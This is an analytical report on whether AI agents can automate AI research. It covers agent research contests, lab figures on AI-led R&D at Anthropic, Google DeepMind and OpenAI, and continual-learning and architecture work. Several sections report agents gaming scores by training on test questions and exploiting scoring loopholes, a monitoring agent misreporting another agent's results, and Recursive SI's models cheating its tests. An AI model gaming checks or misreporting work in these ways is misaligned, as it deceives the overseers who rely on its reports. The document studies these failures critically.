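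*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why such acceptances are weak evidence. Developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and peer review is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

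The team therefore gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had original authors review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. Each agent used Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, access to GPUs and the web, and AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

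The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, debugging their GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Their literature reviews impressed the original authors, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own.

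The agents were much worse at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, called its main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

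The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though they needed to redesign the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This study covers only two questions. Its reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Narayanan, a co-author, predicted in July that people would keep the more creative part of research. But the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex system and found nearly all the same weaknesses.

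Newer models may do better. In Prime Intellect's August test, Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8. The strongest models in that test also went back to ideas that had failed earlier, which the agents in this study rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 5.

### How research agents fail

Agents sometimes raise their score without doing the task. In the experiment Ben Rank described in July, some agents trained on the test questions. Prime Intellect saw other tricks in its earlier speedruns, such as agents exploiting the freedom to choose how many training runs counted towards the statistical test. In August the company fixed the number at eight and put the scoring program beyond the agents' reach. An independent AI monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

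Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant gaming. Their agents started with more attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Cheating therefore depends heavily on the setup, and a laboratory can prevent much of it once it knows the loopholes. Core Automation would have to find the loopholes in each new kind of experiment.

Even an honest agent can report gains that don't replicate. In METR's July test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR retested them. The best models made real gains, though METR thought only about 70% of their changes would meet the standards of the contest's maintainer.

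Agents can also mislead the people supervising them. In May, Prime Intellect used a Claude agent to monitor the two competitors. The monitor reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a valid result of around 2,950. It also wrongly said that Codex had never repeated its experiments with different seeds. A laboratory that uses agents to summarise other agents' work would need to check the summaries as well.

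Rejecting a good idea may be the most damaging mistake for Core Automation, because it may never be noticed. When Prime Intellect's agents tried a new optimiser, they often neglected to retune basic settings such as the learning rate, which can make a good optimiser look bad. Prime Intellect thought the agents dropped SOAP, one of the more complex optimisers, too early in the first round. A version of SOAP was later part of the program that broke the human record.

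Many of the agents' ideas are also less original than they appear. METR found that all four speedrun records credited to agents used techniques that people had already published, either unchanged or with modifications. Nguyen complained that the agent's paper on tables largely repeated parts of two earlier papers.

### Can agents invent a new way to learn?

Agents can clearly tune an existing recipe. They have beaten human records in the speedrun and improved code that experts had already optimised. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents did better than human experts at using weaker models to train stronger ones. This could save Core Automation time and compute. But its central aim is to find learning algorithms and architectures that perform best at scale, and there is much less evidence that agents can help with that.

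Prime Intellect ran the most direct test in May. In one round, it required every idea to pass a novelty check, so the agents could no longer combine published optimisers. None of the many proposals they wrote up improved on the baseline. In August the agents, including Fable 5, again produced no fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or a result of the contest, which rewards small, immediate gains.

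The history of the speedrun supports the second explanation. METR estimated that techniques imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas a further 3.0 times, and inventions only 1.6 times. An agent trying to win would therefore have good reason to start by copying existing techniques.

Searches for new algorithms have had mixed results. *OPTScientist* (2026) gave agents a small programming language for describing optimisers. Separate modules determine properties such as the direction and size of each weight update, and a compiler rejects many invalid combinations before training. The agents found an optimiser that beat strong baselines in the team's own pretraining tests. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), agents improved GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The tests were mostly in mathematics, so it isn't clear whether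 the improvements carry over to tasks such as writing code or using tools.

*CliffSearch* (2026) had less success. The researchers kept the model and data fixed and let agents change only the optimiser. In one set-up, none of the optimisers the agents discovered beat Adam, the standard method the search started from.

The successful searches suggest that agents can produce useful variations on known algorithms. A replacement for gradient descent or the transformer would have to differ from known algorithms much more than these variations do. The agents in OPTScientist could extend their programming language when necessary, which gave them some room to go beyond existing designs, but an optimiser is only one part of a learning algorithm.

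A method developed in a small contest can work at scale. The third record in the NanoGPT speedrun introduced Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Developers later used Muon to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Core Automation could hope to find a similar method by having agents run thousands of cheap experiments.

No agent in these experiments has matched that achievement. AlphaEvolve's improvements reached a commercial model, but they made existing calculations faster. The new optimisers and reinforcement learning methods have not yet been shown to work at that scale.

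## What working labs report about automating their research

The agents in these contests worked on problems that people had chosen and set up. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use agents in the research behind their commercial models, and in autumn 2026 all three published figures on how much the agents contribute. Each company chose what to measure, and most of the figures come from its own staff or software.

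### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company had put the share at 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The filing also shows that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

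Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so the counts are probably accurate. It is less clear what they mean for research. By Amdahl's law, engineers who spend half their time deciding what to build could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made this kind of argument about an earlier Anthropic figure of an eightfold increase. A 45-fold increase means either that agents now do much of the other work too, or that engineers produce a lot of code they wouldn't have thought worth writing by hand.

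In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research AI had led.

The raters might give Claude too much credit. If they classed 10% of human-led work as Claude-led, the estimate would be about 10% even in a month when Claude led nothing. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, the raters can't have made that mistake often in February, when the figure was under 1%. The judgement may be harder now, because it isn't obvious who led the work when a researcher gives an agent a one-sentence goal and corrects it twice over three days. People could check the ratings by judging a random sample of the same work without seeing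 the models' answers.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is therefore better evidence than the exact figure for August. Although Claude wrote nearly all the code, people still led about three quarters of the research.

Anthropic also ran an internal test of judgement, in which it asked Claude to choose the next step at difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web describes this both as choosing a better step than the researcher and as matching the researcher's judgement. If the score counts better choices, Claude usually beat the researcher by April, but if it counts agreement, Claude still disagreed about a third of the time, and some of those disagreements could have been improvements.

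Anthropic's staff can't keep up with everything their agents produce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison between employees, because the keenest users may already have been more productive.

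Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output. Many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Both findings support Tworek's premise that the bottleneck moves to verification. If Core Automation gave each researcher twice as many agents as Anthropic's employees have, with similar output per agent, reading everything could take the whole week.

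### Whether Anthropic's models improve faster

More code and more delegated work don't necessarily produce better models sooner. To test this, METR sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

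METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

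When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's figures fit this account. If Claude led less than 1% of research in February, any speed-up before then must have come mostly from Claude helping people. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that helping people was still the main source of the speed-up in the autumn, and that AI could not yet make highly significant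 contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, so the assessment is stronger than a company's own statement, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

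In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

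### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have more than doubled the speed of a laboratory's researchers if the laboratory's models improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. Suppose the normal yearly rate of progress is *c* + *s*, where *c* is the contribution of compute and *s* is that of algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total rate requires algorithms to contribute 2(*c* + *s*) − *c*, or 2*s* + *c*. That is three times their normal contribution if *c* equals *s*, and 2.5 times if *c* is half of *s*. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

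Cotra models algorithmic progress using the production function with ρ = 0 and equal weights for labour and compute. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

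The agreement between those two numbers is weak support because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

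Researchers also disagree about how to convert a productivity figure into overall progress. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with its Mythos model, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take an increase roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up researchers by about five times would be enough, and reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight. Because these estimates range from five to 40 times, a staff survey alone can't establish how fast a laboratory is progressing.

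METR's estimate bears on whether compute will hold back automated research. If ρ is −1 and labour and compute have equal weight, even unlimited labour can at most double the rate of algorithmic progress without more compute for experiments. Doubling the overall pace would need algorithms to improve 2.5 or three times as fast, so if Anthropic really doubled its pace mainly through extra labour, compute must be a weaker constraint than that. But METR's lower estimate, an overall speed-up of 1.4 times, would need algorithms to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. That is possible even when ρ is −1, so the lower estimate would leave the question open. A tight constraint would be a bigger problem for Core Automation, which has far less compute than Anthropic.

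### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google also has AI write most of its new code. The share that AI generated and people then reviewed rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. A complicated code migration went six times as fast as a similar one a year before.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. The evidence, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), was that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind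 attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, gave a different impression a month later. In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim this process runs without people.

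Both accounts can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose harder problems would have slowed a laboratory's progress by 20%, but AI made up the loss. The capability index would keep rising at its old rate, and AI would still be a major factor in the year's gains.

Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule. Between 13 October and 18 November, Google launched four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which make different trade-offs between speed and depth. Agents that tune and debug could help a team finish several versions sooner without improving the best one. The October report covered only Argon, so the effect may have grown while Google DeepMind was finishing the others. A recent change in pace would take time to appear in an index. If an index normally rises by 12 points a year, doubling that pace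 for two months adds only two points, which might be no more than the usual difference between models.

If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI caused Argon's unusually high score, he contradicted his own laboratory, which gave other reasons for it. The October report is better evidence on this point because it uses a measured trend, while an interview about product launches is partly promotion. But Google DeepMind also has a reason to report no acceleration in a safety document, since a finding of rapid self-improvement would lead to calls for stricter controls.

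Agents write most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but METR found that Anthropic's pace had likely doubled, while Google DeepMind reported no significant change in its own. Publishing the share of code its agents write therefore wouldn't show that Core Automation's research had accelerated.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September 2026 that it had met this goal. By "automated research intern", OpenAI means an AI system that does clearly specified research under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days.

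OpenAI reported that its researchers were using agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were contributing code faster and running more experiments. Agents were also succeeding more often at complex tasks. OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

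Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition is also easier to meet than the word "intern" might suggest, because it doesn't require the system to learn on the job or need less direction over time, as a human intern is supposed to. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point about OpenAI's estimate of how many workdays of tasks its agents perform. The estimate shows how much work researchers hand over, which may include many jobs that nobody would have done before.

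In March 2026, OpenAI's best model solved only 8% of a benchmark of research and engineering problems that had delayed the company's own staff, according to Transformer. A September score on the same problems would show outsiders how much of the improvement was in the difficult parts of the work.

OpenAI's claim is still believable. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled the engineering well and failed mainly at deciding which ideas deserved more work, which OpenAI leaves to people. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also called that weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's commercial interests, so he probably does believe the acceleration is real.

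OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To get there, its agents would have to take over some of the choices OpenAI now lists as human work.

### More code and more finished software

Studies of programmers at other companies help explain how activity can grow so much faster than progress. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

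The low reversal rate is encouraging, because careless code would probably have led to more reversals. But the developers knew their target, and they could have produced more pull requests by splitting large changes into smaller ones. The low rate shows that the changes didn't cause obvious trouble, but it is weak evidence that they were worth making.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured AI's effect on software releases as well as on coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

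Some of the extra activity may have improved the releases in ways that downloads don't capture, such as fixing security flaws. But the gap widens with each step from writing code to finding users. An AI laboratory has a similar sequence, from code to experiments to confirmed results to a better model. OpenAI's figures mostly cover the first half, while METR and Google DeepMind tried to measure the end.

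### Results from a new laboratory

Recursive SI (Recursive Superintelligence) resembles Core Automation more than the large companies do, because it also started with the aim of automating AI research. Its June 2026 results on the NanoGPT speedrun, Karpathy's autoresearch task and Nvidia's kernel benchmark came from a self-contained loop. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes how AI models proposed improvements, designed and ran experiments to test them, and then built in the changes that worked. The most impressive result was an 18% improvement in processing time across 235 kernel tasks.

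The number of tasks makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the models also found ways to get good scores without making the intended improvements, and Recursive SI had to change its tests to prevent this. Recursive SI expects the problem to continue as its systems grow. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of public benefit, wrote that the most important question was whether such results are possible where goals are vaguer, harder to measure and slower to test. A new learning algorithm for large models is slow to test even when its goal is clear.

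Recursive SI has not shown that its loop can replace the main training methods, or that the improved models then improved the loop. But it has published scores on public tasks that outsiders can compare with those of other systems, and an account of how its models cheated, while Core Automation has published neither.

### What "most automated" would require

Core Automation could use measures that larger laboratories and researchers have already tried, but it would have to define them more precisely. The table pairs the closest existing figures with what the company could publish.

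| Measure | Closest published figure | What Core Automation could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Research that agents lead | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | The share of experiments and of compute, with people checking a sample of the ratings |
| Work that needs no person | About 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind | The share of experiments that agents take from idea to conclusion without help |
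| Results that hold up | No rise in reversed changes in the study by He and colleagues | The share of reported gains that survive new seeds and larger models |
| Human attention | Half a week to read all agent output at Anthropic | Hours of human work for each confirmed result |
| Pace of progress | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic, according to METR | Confirmed improvement for a given amount of compute, with and without agents |

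The share of research that agents lead can depend on whether it is measured in experiments or compute. If agents lead 99 experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each and people lead one of a million GPU-hours, agents lead 99% of the experiments, but those experiments use only 9% of the compute. Core Automation could truthfully advertise the first number even if people decided how to use most of its compute, so it would need to publish both.

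The word "most" also requires a comparison with other laboratories for the same period. Anthropic's share rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August, so beating the August figure in December might not put Core Automation ahead. Comparing percentages also favours a small company. It has no large customer base or older products to maintain, and could automate nearly all of a narrow research programme while automating far less work in total than Anthropic.

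An outside evaluator could apply the same definitions to several labs. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from multiple organisations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measures such as AI's share of research. Core Automation could invite the same evaluators and show them its failed experiments as well as its successful ones. The evaluators would need to count the work researchers do to rescue a failing agent, because a lab could otherwise record the finished experiment as automated.

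A high score would still not show that automation helps. Core Automation could test this by selecting a set of similar projects in advance, randomly assigning its researchers to do some with agents and the rest without, and giving both groups the same compute. It could compare how many confirmed improvements each group produced and how many hours its researchers spent. Doing projects without agents would slow the company down for a while, but it could run the test on small models for a modest part of its budget.

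## Experiments on new learning algorithms and architectures

A laboratory could automate all of its research without finding better methods than those it started with. Core Automation has not disclosed which new learning algorithms and architectures it is trying, but other researchers have published experiments on both. Their results indicate roughly how large an improvement would have to be to stand out.

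### Why models forget

The obvious way to make a model learn continually is to keep training it on each new piece of information, but new training changes the weights that older knowledge depends on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights can have this problem. Suppose it predicts the price of a café order by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight and the number of vouchers by another, then adding the results. It first trains on orders without vouchers and learns that a coffee costs $4, so the coffee weight is 4 and the voucher weight is still 0. It then trains only on orders of one coffee with one voucher, which are free. Its prediction of $4 is too high, so gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they reach 2 and −2. The model now prices the new orders correctly, but it predicts that a coffee without a voucher costs $2.

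Weights of 4 and −4 would have been right for both kinds of order. Training on old and new examples together would find them, but that takes more compute as the model must retain more.

A classic remedy that avoids storing old examples comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

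total loss = new loss + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task. *F*ᵢ measures how quickly the model would get worse at the old task if that weight moved. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the pull is stronger the further the weight has moved and the more it matters to the old task.

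In the café example, the coffee weight has an *F* of 1 and the voucher weight an *F* of 0, because none of the old orders included a voucher. The spring holds the coffee weight at 4, and the voucher weight is free to move to −4, so the model gets both kinds of order right. If the springs were equally stiff, with an *F* of 1 for both weights, a λ of 2 and a loss of half the squared error, the weights would settle at 3 and −1. The model would then price a coffee at $3 instead of $4, and a coffee with a voucher at $2 instead of $0.

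Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on a network that learned ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, the network never learned more than one game, but with the penalty it learned several. In a 2025 paper with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues replicated the method on image recognition and found that it greatly reduced forgetting but made new tasks slightly slower to learn.

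The café model could keep its old knowledge because it had a spare weight. A language model has billions of weights, but an enormous number of facts and skills share them. Each new task adds more springs, which leaves less room to learn the next one. The formula also treats every weight separately, so it can miss damage from moving several weights together.

### Recent ways to learn in the weights

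Another approach is to train only weights that little else depends on. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. The model read only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token. For each new fact, the method trained only the 500 slots that the model used most heavily for that fact relative to ordinary text.

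The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights, and by only 11% with sparse memory. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

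That model had its memory slots from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to models that had already finished pretraining and also found little forgetting. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reported a more mixed result for a model with 0.5 billion weights. The model's score on a medical exam rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its general abilities changed by no more than about one point. With LoRA or full finetuning, the model forgot more but also learned more.

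*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) presents probably the strongest result of 2026 on learning several skills in sequence. Developers usually teach a skill by training a model to copy an expert's answers, which can move it far from its normal behaviour. The new method instead uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, is given a question and an expert's answer, while the other, the student, is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

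This works because a model can often follow an example in its context before it has learned the skill. In a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time without help and 100% with a demonstration. A model trained by copying also ended up about twice as far from the original model's behaviour as the teacher was, so a student learning from the teacher had less to change. One model then learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary copying, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as it started another.

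Three skills are few compared with what a deployed model would encounter in a year. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that self-distillation is powerful but fragile, and that forgetting accumulates as a model moves through more domains. Forgetting was worst on tasks that resembled the new one but needed different behaviour. By October, *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) had reported better results from a rival approach. Self-distillation also needs an expert's demonstration, which doesn't exist for a problem nobody has solved, so it doesn't provide the ability to learn from failure that Tworek wants.

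*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on invented facts and then on 20 to 100 more. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but were much worse at using it. Training on many rewordings cut the gap between reciting and using a fact from 27.4 points to 5.4.

### HOPE and learning at several speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical change. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the weights that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper's architecture, HOPE, adds blocks of weights that update at speeds between these two extremes. The faster blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while the slower ones retain it for longer. HOPE also has a component that learns how to update itself, so the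 designers don't have to fix the whole update rule in advance.

To test continual learning, the Google-led team added blocks of this kind to Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. On three tests of sorting text into a growing number of categories, the new models did better than both elastic weight consolidation and the same models using only in-context learning.

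In a harder test, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, from material in their context. The ordinary model did far worse when it studied the languages one after the other than when it studied each alone. When HOPE had three extra levels of memory, it could learn both in sequence and almost match the ordinary model's scores from studying each alone. The team still says that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more.

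*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) uses a related idea, periodically moving new knowledge from a fast, fragile memory into weights that change more slowly. The brain may work similarly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting everything else, while the neocortex changes gradually. The comparison is a reasonable source of ideas, but only experiments can show whether a particular design works in a language model.

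*Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if techniques like these scale, general-purpose AI may be closer than many researchers expect. But Lin, Shenfeld, Behrouz and their colleagues tested continual learning on models with at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models have.

### Learning from notes and context

Pachocki would rather make models better at learning from context than change their weights after deployment. Some researchers count learning from context as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for example, defines it to include agents that update their weights, their stored notes and skills, or both. Core Automation could therefore announce a continual learner whose weights never change, although Tworek has said he wants a model's internal knowledge to change.

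*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives models sequences of related tasks in six areas to measure how much they learn from experience without changing their weights. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches for each question and scores better if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers what it has discovered should need fewer searches as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

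The benchmark compares each agent's score with the score it gets when it starts every question afresh, without memory. The agent's gain is the difference divided by the largest possible improvement. For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The best system kept the whole history in the context of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often stuck with early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong, which supports part of Tworek's complaint. Newer models may do better than those tested, which date from the first half of 2026.

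None of these agents updated its weights, so the benchmark doesn't show whether updating them would have helped. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that update weights with methods that don't, and finds that whether updating helps depends on what changes. Reinforcement learning during use was the most effective way to keep up with changing facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the feedback. Compressing the context saved resources without making models much better at learning new tasks.

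*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) comes closer to the experiment that could settle the disagreement between Tworek and Pachocki. It compares agents that adapt through their context, their weights or both. Agents with stored experience needed to look up less. Adding a form of reinforcement learning kept that benefit and led them to inspect and check their work more, but a self-distillation method did not reliably do the same. Updating the weights can therefore improve how an agent uses its stored experience, depending on the algorithm.

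### Why attention is expensive

The computation needed to keep everything in context grows quickly as the text gets longer. In the names model, each letter's query is compared with its own key and the key of every earlier letter. The four letters of "emma" require 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons, and a name with eight letters requires 36. For *n* tokens the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the length. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons, and a text 100 times as long requires about 5 billion, or 10,000 times as many.

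The model also has to store the keys and values. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one standard attention layer in a model with 7 billion weights needs 512 mebibytes of memory for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a common memory-saving version needs 128.

State-space models such as Mamba, and the closely related linear recurrent networks, avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text. They update the summary after each token instead of looking back at all the earlier ones, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. The recurrent layer that Merrill and colleagues used, a version of Gated DeltaNet, needs about one mebibyte of memory however long the text is.

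Its summary is a grid of numbers, *S*, and each token changes it as follows:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ αₜ(*I* − 2βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

As in attention, *k* is a key and *v* is a value. *I* is the identity matrix, which alone would leave *S* unchanged. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes everything in the summary fade a little. The part with β changes what the layer has stored under the current key, and the last term adds the new value. The layer erases the old value when β is 0.5 and reverses its sign when β is close to 1, which lets it track something that switches back and forth, such as whether a light is on after many presses of its switch.

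A summary of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text. In one test by Merrill and colleagues, models had to recall one bit from a list. The purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, while the transformer stayed almost perfect. When the models had to follow a long series of changes, the recurrent model was nearly perfect and the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. A hybrid with both kinds of layer did well on both tests.

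### What "scales better" means

A simple formula for loss separates an architecture whose lead over the transformer grows with compute from one whose lead stays the same:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. *A* sets the size of the gap between *L* and *E* at a given amount of compute, and α sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows.

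For language models, α is small. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates as low as 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute reduces the gap above *E* by only 11%, so a small reduction in *A* saves a lot of compute. If a new design has an *A* that is 10% lower, the old design needs (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8 times, as much compute to match it at any scale.

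The benefit of a higher α grows with compute. The table lists how much more compute the old design would need to match each of two new designs, one with a 10% lower *A* and the other with a 10% higher α (0.055 instead of 0.05). The design with the higher α is assumed to tie with the old one in a small test.

| Compute, relative to the small test | Advantage from a 10% lower *A* | Advantage from a 10% higher α |
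|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 times | None |
| 1,000 | 8.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 million | 8.2 times | 4 times |
| 1 billion | 8.2 times | 7.9 times |

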